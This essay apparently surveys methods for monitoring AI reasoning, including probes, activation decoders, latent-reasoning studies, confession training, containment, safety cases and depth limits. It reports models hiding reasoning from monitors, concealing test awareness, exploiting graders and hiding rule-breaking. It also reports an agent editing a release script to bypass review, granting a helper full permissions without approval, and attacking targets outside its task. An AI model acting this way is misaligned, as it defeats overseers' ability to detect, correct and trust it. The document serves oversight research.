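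| Training models to report misconduct | A model that describes its own conduct truthfully | Promising in stress tests | Probably works, but needs testing again |
| Containment and narrow permissions | Barriers the agent cannot get around or reconfigure | Well, if engineers set them up correctly | Works, unless the new model is able enough to break out |
| Better-aligned goals | Evidence that the goals are good | Improving, but hard to verify | The goals may last, but some of the evidence may not |

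### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations while the model works. Take a text of *n* tokens, and let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be the lists of activations for those tokens at one layer. The simplest kind of probe computes a score:

*s* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *w*·*x*ⱼ + *b*

Here *w* is a list of weights, and *w*·*x*ⱼ is the sum of token *j*'s activations, each multiplied by its weight. Developers set *w* and *b* by training the probe on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. The function σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, and the probe raises a flag if that number exceeds a chosen threshold.

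Probes need little extra computation because they read activations the model has already computed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system did better still. It used the probe's result when the score was very high or very low and sent the other 8% of cases to a language model. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

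The probes' main weakness was unfamiliar input. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging dilutes the signal. For example, if each harmless token scores −1, each of 50 harmful tokens scores 9, and the probe flags any average above zero, then it flags a 200-token prompt, which averages 1.5, but misses a 20,000-token prompt with the same 50 harmful tokens, which averages about −0.98. Kramár and colleagues reduced this problem by using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average, but their probes still performed poorly on some unfamiliar attacks.

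Detecting a request is also easier than detecting a motive. Anyone can collect requests for help with cyberattacks, but it is much harder to collect activations from a coding agent that is secretly sabotaging a backup. A probe also detects only what its developers trained it to detect, whereas a chain of thought can reveal a motive that nobody thought to look for. For example, a probe trained to detect the theft of test answers would not have shown investigators that the agents in the Hugging Face attack mostly wanted to fool the scorer.

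Every neural network has activations, so probes should work on new architectures. But each new model arranges its activations differently, so developers would have to train new probes and find new labelled examples. Minor changes in how a company runs the same model matter less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes and found that, for a fixed input, they were robust to changes in numerical precision and in the number of inputs processed together.

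### Turning activations into text

The logit lens is the simplest way to translate activations into words. At the end of a forward pass, a model multiplies its last activations by a matrix *W* to give every token in its vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to activations *h* from an earlier layer:

*p* = softmax(*Wh*)

The softmax function turns the scores from the logit lens into probabilities. If a model is working out how many days it takes to write three 400-page books at 20 pages a day, the lens might show "1200", the total number of pages, at a middle layer before the model answers "60".

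Anthropic developed a refinement called the Jacobian lens. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and judged the new lens better than the old one. The new lens shows some of the intermediate results a model holds, but little about how the model computed them. *Anthropic's J-Lens* found that running it continuously takes almost no computation if it looks for only a small set of words. *J-Lens* describes a failed attempt to reproduce the results on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, so the lens may not work on every model.

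Both lenses produce single tokens, while a trained decoder can write sentences. The most developed kind is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced at Anthropic. It has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer, *V*, receives the activations for one token and writes a short explanation. The reconstructor, *R*, sees only that explanation and tries to recover the activations. Training reduces the average squared error:

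*L* = E‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖², where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The best evidence from a frontier model comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and checked whether any of the explanations for those tokens indicated that the model thought it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested in its text. The signs appeared in 4% of ordinary coding sessions, which amounted to two sessions, both about designing evaluations. They became rarer when the researchers made the test prompts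 more realistic.

NLAs can also help when nobody knows what to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

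However, NLAs take a lot of compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each token it explains, so explaining every token of a 1,000-token chain of thought would take 500,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A company could instead use an NLA only after another monitor raises a flag. If there were 1,000 flags an hour and the NLA explained 50 sampled tokens for each, it would write 25 million tokens an hour. That is a quarter of the 100 million tokens the company's agents would write if they took 200,000 actions an hour and wrote 500 tokens for each.

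### Is the decoded text true?

Suppose an NLA is used on the coding agent that made the nightly backup skip locked files, and its output includes the claim that the agent knows the customer database will be left out. If the claim is true, the company may have found sabotage. But NLA outputs often include made-up details. For a text about Korean history, one output named a historical source that the text never mentioned. An engineer can catch that kind of error by reading the text, but can't check a claim about what the agent knew in the same way.

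Reconstruction tests whether an explanation contains enough information to recover the activations, but it reveals very little about whether any single claim in the explanation is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activations, as a library's shelf number identifies a book without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this with an experiment that made one claim in an explanation false. The false version still picked out the right activations from 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the original. It increased the reconstruction error by only 0.06 degrees, whereas an explanation of different activations increased it by 23.86 degrees.

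Other checks on these explanations work better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They also tested whether an explanation described something that affected the model's behaviour. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the prompt also said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model chose even numbers without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then chose odd numbers more often. This is good evidence that the explanation had captured something that affected the model's choice, although the model's original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

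Researchers can also test natural language autoencoders (NLAs) using questions with known answers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify a writer's native language, a writer's age group or the period of a book. The model usually did better when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text, so the explanations contained knowledge that it could not report directly. But longer training did not make the NLAs better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and it made them worse on some other tests.

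Researchers disagree about whether training makes the inventions more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims, while *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupported details increased. Lek, Xia and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the training, as did Bazzani and Mossing, who rewarded claims that a judge could verify. Bazzani and Mossing used this reward only briefly because longer use made the explanations vague.

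Activations may be harder to fake than written reasoning. *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs* argues that a model generally has to represent what it is doing in order to do it. This is plausible, but Kowalski, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* that most models can partly control their own activations when told to.

A new architecture could make decoding harder. NLAs rely on a copy of the model to put activations into words, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that some information may not be expressible in words. This limit matters most for models with long latent chains of thought, whose steps can drift away from human concepts.

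### Monitoring latent reasoning directly

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* compared written and latent reasoning in versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. One version wrote out its reasoning, and another answered immediately. Two others used latent reasoning, passing activations from step to step instead of writing text. CODI, the weakly supervised version, learned mainly from the final answer and from a copy of itself that reasoned in text. SIM-CoT, the strongly supervised version, was also trained so that a decoder could recover the corresponding written step from each latent step.

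The models answered school mathematics problems and common-sense questions with a hint from the user that suggested the correct answer. The monitor had to tell whether the model had relied on the hint. A model relied on it if it gave the suggested answer with the hint and a different answer without it. Because the hint was correct, the monitor couldn't just look for wrong answers. Some models originally did worse with a hint, so the researchers had to train the models to use hints. After this training, CODI solved 54% of the mathematics problems without a hint and 95% with one.

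Some monitors were language models that read either the written reasoning or a translation of the latent steps made with the logit lens or SIM-CoT's decoder. Others were probes that read the activations for the final answer. The score is the chance that a monitor ranks a random case where the monitored model relied on the hint above a random case where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows average scores for monitors that the researchers trained for the task. "New" means a dataset that the monitor had not trained on. The scores for familiar data are calculated from the reported changes.

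| Model's reasoning | Monitor | Familiar mathematics | New mathematics | Familiar questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Reads the text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written | Probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Latent, weak supervision | Reads logit lens output | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Latent, weak supervision | Probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Latent, strong supervision | Reads logit lens output | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
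| Latent, strong supervision | Probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The conclusion that latent reasoning is not necessarily less monitorable is based on results from familiar data, where it was about as easy to monitor as written reasoning, and sometimes easier. The type of task mattered more than whether the reasoning was latent or written. In mathematics, written reasoning often revealed that the model had relied on a hint, because the last calculation contradicted the answer. Such contradictions appeared in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others. They were rarer in common-sense questions, which allow many plausible arguments for the same answer. When the researchers created contradictions by swapping in reasoning from other questions, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

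Strong supervision did not help in SIM-CoT. On common-sense questions, the decoder meant to make its latent steps readable produced the same uninformative phrase, beginning with "People", for every step. The probe for this model did barely better than guessing on new questions. A developer who relied on the probe would see good test results, but the monitor would fail on unfamiliar work.

The study shows that activations can reveal one known behaviour, given many labelled examples. Having a known target and labelled examples may explain why its probes detected reliance on hints when Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs made little progress on a similar task. Its models had also been specially trained to use hints, which may have made this reliance unusually easy to detect. The study did not test whether a monitor could find a plan that nobody had described in advance, the ability overseers would most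 miss if written reasoning disappeared. The models were also tiny, and earlier research suggests that latent steps contribute little to answering questions of this kind, so there may have been little hidden reasoning to detect.

### Rewarding readable reasoning

Developers would need less decoding if they could train models to keep writing useful reasoning, but this training can backfire, depending on what they reward. Suppose a grader penalises the coding agent whenever its reasoning mentions switching off a security check. The agent can avoid the penalty by leaving the check on, or by switching it off without writing about it. If switching it off also makes the tests pass, the training favours doing so without mentioning it. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* cites experiments in which training against a monitor taught models to disguise their written reasoning.

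Rewarding a model for admitting that it is cheating is safer than punishing it for the admission. Verbalization fine-tuning trains a model to acknowledge in its reasoning when it is exploiting a flaw in how it is graded. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, this reduced undetected exploitation from 88% to 6%. The method makes cheating visible to a monitor, but the model may cheat as often as before.

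OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a related method that does not use the chain of thought. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it broke any rules, and training rewards this confession only for honesty. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests Confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports that models broke a rule and then hid it 4.4% of the time in stress tests. One model's confessions became more accurate as it got better at deceiving a weak judge with its main answers.

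Training a model to confess misconduct is more likely to keep working under a new architecture than training it to reason readably, because a model that reasoned in activations could still confess. But developers can reward an honest confession only when they can find out what happened, so a model might learn to admit only the kinds of misconduct that graders can check.

Developers could also train a model to make its activations easier to decode, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes. The same danger applies if they also reward activations that look harmless. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, worries that this would teach models to produce activations that look harmless when decoded, making the decoder less useful for audits. Developers therefore need at least one inspection method that they never train against.

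### Containment and narrow permissions

Containment works the same way whether a model reasons in English or in activations. OpenAI relied partly on containment during Astra's development. It encrypted copies of the model, tightened access to them and began with a period of restricted internal use. It also paused work that did not yet meet the new rules.

Containment reduces how much useful work an agent can do. Suppose a company has 1,000 coding agents, and each needs to change a live system once a day. If the agents may only propose these changes, and an engineer needs 20 minutes to check and apply each one, the company needs about 42 engineers working eight-hour days. Containment also still requires people to be able to read and understand what an agent produces, because even an agent in a perfect sandbox can affect the outside world if people use its code.

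Permissions also have to be beyond the agent's control. In one of OpenAI's simulations of internal coding work, a rule blocked releases from unreviewed code, and Astra edited the release script to allow an exception. In another, a user asked for a helper that would run every hour and fix failing tests. Astra gave the helper every available permission across three connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions. A company that lets agents set up other agents therefore needs limits that no agent can change.

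Greater ability might weaken these barriers, though a change of architecture alone would not. OpenAI reports that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems. A model with those skills may be able to escape a sandbox that contained a weaker one.

### Could developers rely on better goals instead?

OpenAI calls alignment its "primary lever" against misconduct by its models and describes monitoring as an additional layer. A model with good goals would behave well even if its reasoning were unreadable, but a developer has to decide whether a model has such goals, and some of the evidence comes from its chain of thought.

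In OpenAI's simulations of internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged fewer than half as many responses from Astra as from GPT-5.6 Sol for serious misconduct. This comparison would mean much less if Astra behaved better only because it recognised a test. OpenAI therefore searched the chains of thought for signs that the models suspected they were being tested, and found them in 9.6% of Astra's responses and 2.8% of Sol's. On tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

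That comparison removes only the suspicions that the models wrote down. Astra writes less than Sol, and the audit of Opus 4.6 suggests that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI also ran a check that didn't depend on models admitting suspicion, in which a judge tried to tell simulated transcripts from real ones. The judge mistook Astra's simulated transcript for the real one 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would produce that mistake 50% of the time, so the simulation was fairly realistic. OpenAI considers the 42.6% figure more informative than the comparison about the effect of test awareness.

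Apollo Research, an outside tester, faced the same difficulty. It found written signs of test awareness in 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra's awareness with GPT-5.5's instead.

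As with random samples of actions, 1,000 clean results from independent tests support an upper limit of about 0.3% on the rate of misconduct. If the model recognised 506 of the tests and might have behaved well for that reason, the other 494 support a weaker limit of about 0.6%. If the developer cannot tell which tests the model recognised, it cannot calculate a limit without assuming how many it recognised.

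Critics of OpenAI's system card object that the company uses chains of thought as evidence of alignment while reporting that they have become less informative. *GPT-6 Astra*, an essay on the card, calls several of its claims unjustified and argues that some of the apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. The objection is strongest for claims about why Astra behaved as it did. OpenAI has another model read Astra's chain of thought to measure how often Astra adjusts its behaviour because it expects someone to be checking. The company acknowledges that this reasoning may not stay readable.

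The objection is weaker for claims about what Astra did. Testers can check whether a model attacked a system or deleted a file without reading its reasoning. In simulated security challenges, for example, UK AISI found that Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. But Astra often wrote that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI could not tell how much this influenced its actions, so it is less clear what the counts imply about real systems.

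Goal-level safeguards therefore also depend partly on readable reasoning. A model could keep good goals without it, but developers would find it harder to show that the model had them. OpenAI partly accepts this. It has said that it will not let monitoring degrade beyond a certain limit "without new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", meaning evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Anthropic's use of NLAs to detect unspoken test awareness is one such way. It can work without the model writing anything down, but only if the decoded explanations are true.

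## How could anyone tell that a safeguard's assumptions have stopped holding?

A chain-of-thought monitor raises fewer alarms when an agent starts to behave better, but also when the agent stops writing down its reasoning. A company that only counts alarms can't tell which has happened. It has to decide in advance what each safeguard relies on, how to measure that, and which result would make it reconsider the safeguard.

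### Safety cases

Engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases to tell when assumptions have stopped holding. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and supports each with evidence, and some of its steps hold only under stated assumptions. For example, engineers might argue that a bridge is safe as long as no lorry on it weighs more than 40 tonnes. If the government later allows heavier lorries, somebody has to redo the argument, even though the bridge hasn't changed.

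*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that safety cases can inform a company's decisions about developing a model and using it internally, as well as deploying it. Internal use matters here because agents can do harm inside a company before any customer has access to them.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The guidelines keep automated graders away from the model's step-by-step reasoning so that the reasoning remains useful for monitoring. They also call for developers to track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress, and to store transcripts where nobody can alter them. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new behaviour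 emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also covers deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI treats monitorability as a condition for effective monitoring and measures it during training and before deployment. It relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's alignment, so a fall in monitorability would probably weaken its case most at that stage.

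### One claim for the coding agent

The company with the coding agents could write one claim of its safety case like this. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent cannot carry out a sabotage plan that would take an engineer ten minutes or more to devise without a monitor flagging it |
| Assumption | The agent has to write out planning of that length, in words the monitor understands |
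| Measurements | The agent's time horizon without a chain of thought on new planning problems, and the share of planted sabotage tasks that the monitor flags |
| Triggers for review | A horizon above five minutes, a missed task among 59, a new model, more loops per token, or memory that is not text |
| Until the review ends | The agent can propose changes to live systems but not make them |

The horizon limit is half the plan length in the claim because an agent with a ten-minute horizon could devise half of all ten-minute plans without writing anything. The test uses 59 planted tasks because a monitor that catches 95% of sabotage would catch all 59 only about 5% of the time (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). A perfect score therefore gives the company about 95% confidence that the monitor catches more than 95% of sabotage, at least of the kind planted.

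If the company had used UK AISI's mathematics results as a stand-in for planning, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed with a horizon of 3.6 minutes, but GPT-6 Astra, at 30.9 minutes, would have exceeded the limit sixfold. Contamination may have inflated Astra's figure, but a trigger only has to start a review, where reviewers can test the agent on fresh problems. A new model is a trigger in itself because an annual review could have come months too late.

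OpenAI has tested the assumption more directly by telling Astra to solve mathematics problems secretly while it worked on a software task. Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve these problems. A monitor with the full record always noticed. This is good evidence that Astra cannot yet hide long reasoning, although the monitor knew to look for irrelevant mathematics, which is easier to recognise than an unfamiliar plan. The result also doesn't cover plans that need fewer than 1,000 tokens.

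### What each indicator misses

A developer can calculate opaque serial depth before it trains a model. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, D the number of activations per token and T the number of tokens in the context. The half-brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 activations per token and a context of 128,000 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running 20 of its layers twice would raise the depth to about 6,880. Running those 20 layers eight times would raise it to about 17,200, slightly more than the depth of any open reasoning model they examined.

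But a depth report on Astra would have been hard to interpret. OpenAI puts Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but Sheffield and colleagues think it possible that OpenAI's intermediate models were shallower than GPT-4. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. A rough rule from open models is that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without writing. If that rule applies to Astra, an increase of about 2.3 times would account for the whole ninefold jump in its horizon. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether depth increased that much. A depth report also wouldn't reveal whether agents share parts of their attention caches, which can let them exchange a lot of unreadable information while adding little depth.

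Developers can measure a model's capability without a chain of thought only after training it. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests comparing this with overall capability, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Suppose that in past models, each one-point gain in overall capability came with a 0.8-point gain without a chain of thought. If a new design gains five points overall and ten without a chain of thought, the past trend accounts for only four of those ten, and the design deserves a closer look.

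The comparison detects designs that favour hidden reasoning, but it would miss a steady decline. If every new model followed the trend exactly, none would stand out, even as the plans they could make without writing out their reasoning grew longer each year. The company's safety case therefore also needs the absolute level of this ability. Sheffield and colleagues add that the test is hard to standardise. Without a chain of thought, a model may perform below its ability or deliberately do badly. Heavy training for the test can prevent this, but it may also teach the model new abilities.

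Monitorability tests come closest to measuring what the company wants to know, but their scores can mislead. In the intervention tests, researchers run each problem 30 times with a change, such as a hint, and 30 times without it. They originally kept every problem on which the change seemed to have an effect. But when a change has no real effect, chance makes about half of the estimated effects positive, and the monitor loses marks for missing an influence that didn't exist. Guan and colleagues found that this had produced a false fall in monitorability late in one of OpenAI's training runs, which would have led a company using the score as a trigger to stop training for no reason. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem counts and the other 40% to calculate the score. Under the new method, too few problems remained in the later part of that run to report a score.

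The opposite error, overestimating monitorability, is more dangerous. Astra became less monitorable when OpenAI told it to, so a model that scores well in a test could still be harder to monitor elsewhere. Test results also depend on the tasks, the monitor and the time available. UK AISI could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

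### Defining depth without loopholes

A depth figure is useful only if a developer can't lower it by relabelling parts of the model. Sheffield and colleagues' rule counts tokens as readable if they remain the kind of data the model first learned from human material. The rule also bars developers from adding new kinds of output. Much of their paper is about ways to satisfy the wording of such a rule without serving its purpose.

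For example, a developer could take a model that reasons in activations and add a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activations into long blocks of text and back again at every step. The logs would be full of English, but if the text preserved the activations almost perfectly, the model would reason just as it had before, and the developer could remove the text to save computation. The definition counts this system as deep because training has optimised the words to encode activations. Under the definition, a developer also can't feed the model an average of several tokens and count it as text, because the average has no counterpart in language. Nor can the developer report the depth of a shallower model just because that model gets the same benchmark scores.

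The rule misses some risks. An ordinary model trained on text written by a deep one would still count as shallow, but it might pick up skills from the deep model, such as hiding messages in its text. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies disclose this kind of training. They also recommend tracking the greatest depth a company uses in practice, because some designs can run more loops on some inputs than on others.

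They considered a simpler rule that would limit only how much information passes between steps. It would require little judgement but would allow a model that reasons in invented tokens. Another rule would require the reasoning to stay readable, which is closer to what overseers want. But developers can't know before training whether the reasoning will stay readable, and the rule would encourage them to train models to write reasoning that looks clean. A stricter test would have another system paraphrase the reasoning every few steps. If the model still worked as well, it probably wasn't relying on a code. This test also has to wait until after training, and frequent paraphrasing is expensive.

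### Reports, recommendations and promises

Redwood Research wants companies to report the depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This would include internal prototypes, partly because a company can abandon an unreadable design more easily at an early stage. Outside evaluators would verify the reports. They might not need to see the designs, since interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough. To reveal less, a company could report a model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth.

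Companies would also share their evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings. Each company would also publish a policy that explains which designs it considers risky, what evidence it would need to approve one, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. The policy may matter most, because a company can't quietly lower a published standard of evidence after a disappointing test.

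Unlike Redwood's proposal, Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), published by an industry body in January, advises companies on which designs to prefer. It recommends that developers favour architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning until other methods give similar insight, and that they avoid training the text to "look nice". Both recommendations begin with "all else equal", and the brief adds that other considerations may override them. A developer whose new design cuts costs by 15% could reasonably argue that all else is not equal. The brief also recommends that developers publish monitorability results, which would at least let outsiders see the effects of such a choice.

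OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring degrade "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that the company did not explain how it might define the limit. The promise allows an exception if there is new evidence of good behaviour, which is reasonable in principle because a better source could replace the chain of thought. But without a number, or a description of the evidence that would qualify, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company has broken its promise with a future model. OpenAI has said that if monitorability keeps falling as it did with Astra, it would probably soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misconduct.

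OpenAI has made a more specific promise to publish monitorability results for its frontier reasoning models, and it kept that promise with Astra even though the results were unflattering. According to Guan and colleagues, the promise applies for as long as monitorability remains an important layer of OpenAI's safety strategy. OpenAI could therefore stop publishing once it decided to rely on something else, which is when outsiders would most want to see the results.

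Later arrangements rely more on outsiders. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, which will place six people inside the company for four months. Apollo will assess, among other claims, whether the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

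thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Such a body could maintain a shared definition of depth and receive the companies' reports. The essay also says that OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had regressed on honesty and on staying within its authorised tasks. The decision shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a finished model because of its own safety tests, though monitorability was not the stated reason in this case.

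### Should developers agree not to build unreadable models?

After the reports about Astra's architecture, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, replied to Jakub Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Kahn reports that he urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard and stressed that it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will. According to Axios, Pachocki has since told reporters that OpenAI is discussing possible "concrete standards" with outside organisations.

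The case for a shared rule rests on competition. A developer that adopts a cheaper, less readable design keeps the savings, while everyone bears the added risk. How long developers would keep a voluntary promise to avoid such designs therefore depends on the size of the savings. If looping saves 6.8% to 18% of training computation, as the stricter comparison found, a developer that refuses to use it needs about 7% to 22% more computation for the same result. A rich company could afford that. If the savings were 50% to 90%, as in the studies Kahn mentions, the developer would need two to ten times as much, and few developers would keep their promises.

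Unreadable reasoning also protects trade secrets, because competitors can train their models on a chain of thought but can't easily copy reasoning that never appears as text. This is probably a weaker incentive, since developers can already show customers only a summary. Secrecy matters more as an obstacle to verification. Redwood Research accepts that its proposed reports would reveal some intellectual property and argues that the public interest justifies it.

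Others would tie limits to evidence. The Frontier Model Forum prefers readable architectures only until other methods catch up, and under Redwood's proposal a company could clear a risky design by testing it. This approach avoids banning a model like DiffusionGemma, whose intermediate states proved fairly easy to understand. However, the best evidence about a large model comes after the company has paid to train it, when it has a strong incentive to interpret the results generously. A published standard, outside reviewers, and a depth limit that applies before training would help with this problem.

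Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, now an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributes the fall in monitorability to models becoming more intelligent, not to changes in architecture. Pachocki holds the same view. Both work for the company whose design is in dispute, but OpenAI's research on pre-training gives them some support. If they are right, banning looped models would not remove the main cause of the decline. Architecture could still reduce monitorability, though, because a latent chain of thought could add far more hidden reasoning than Astra's design appears to.

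A more practical objection is that a limit on depth would be hard to enforce. Anyone can calculate the depth of an open model, but the most capable models are closed, and a company can change the number of loops after training. Interviews and whistleblowers might reveal a large programme to build latent reasoning, because it would involve many people, but they would be less likely to reveal a change from two loops to three. A workable limit would therefore have to allow small increases in depth and target very large ones.

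For example, suppose developers agreed not to exceed five times the depth of today's deepest standard model. If depth kept growing at its current rate of about 1.22 times a year, standard transformers would reach that limit in about eight years. A model as deep as today's deepest that reasoned in activations would exceed it on its sixth latent step. The rule would permit moderate looping, which would disappoint people who think recurrent depth should never be used, and it would not restrict models that learn to reason better within the same depth.
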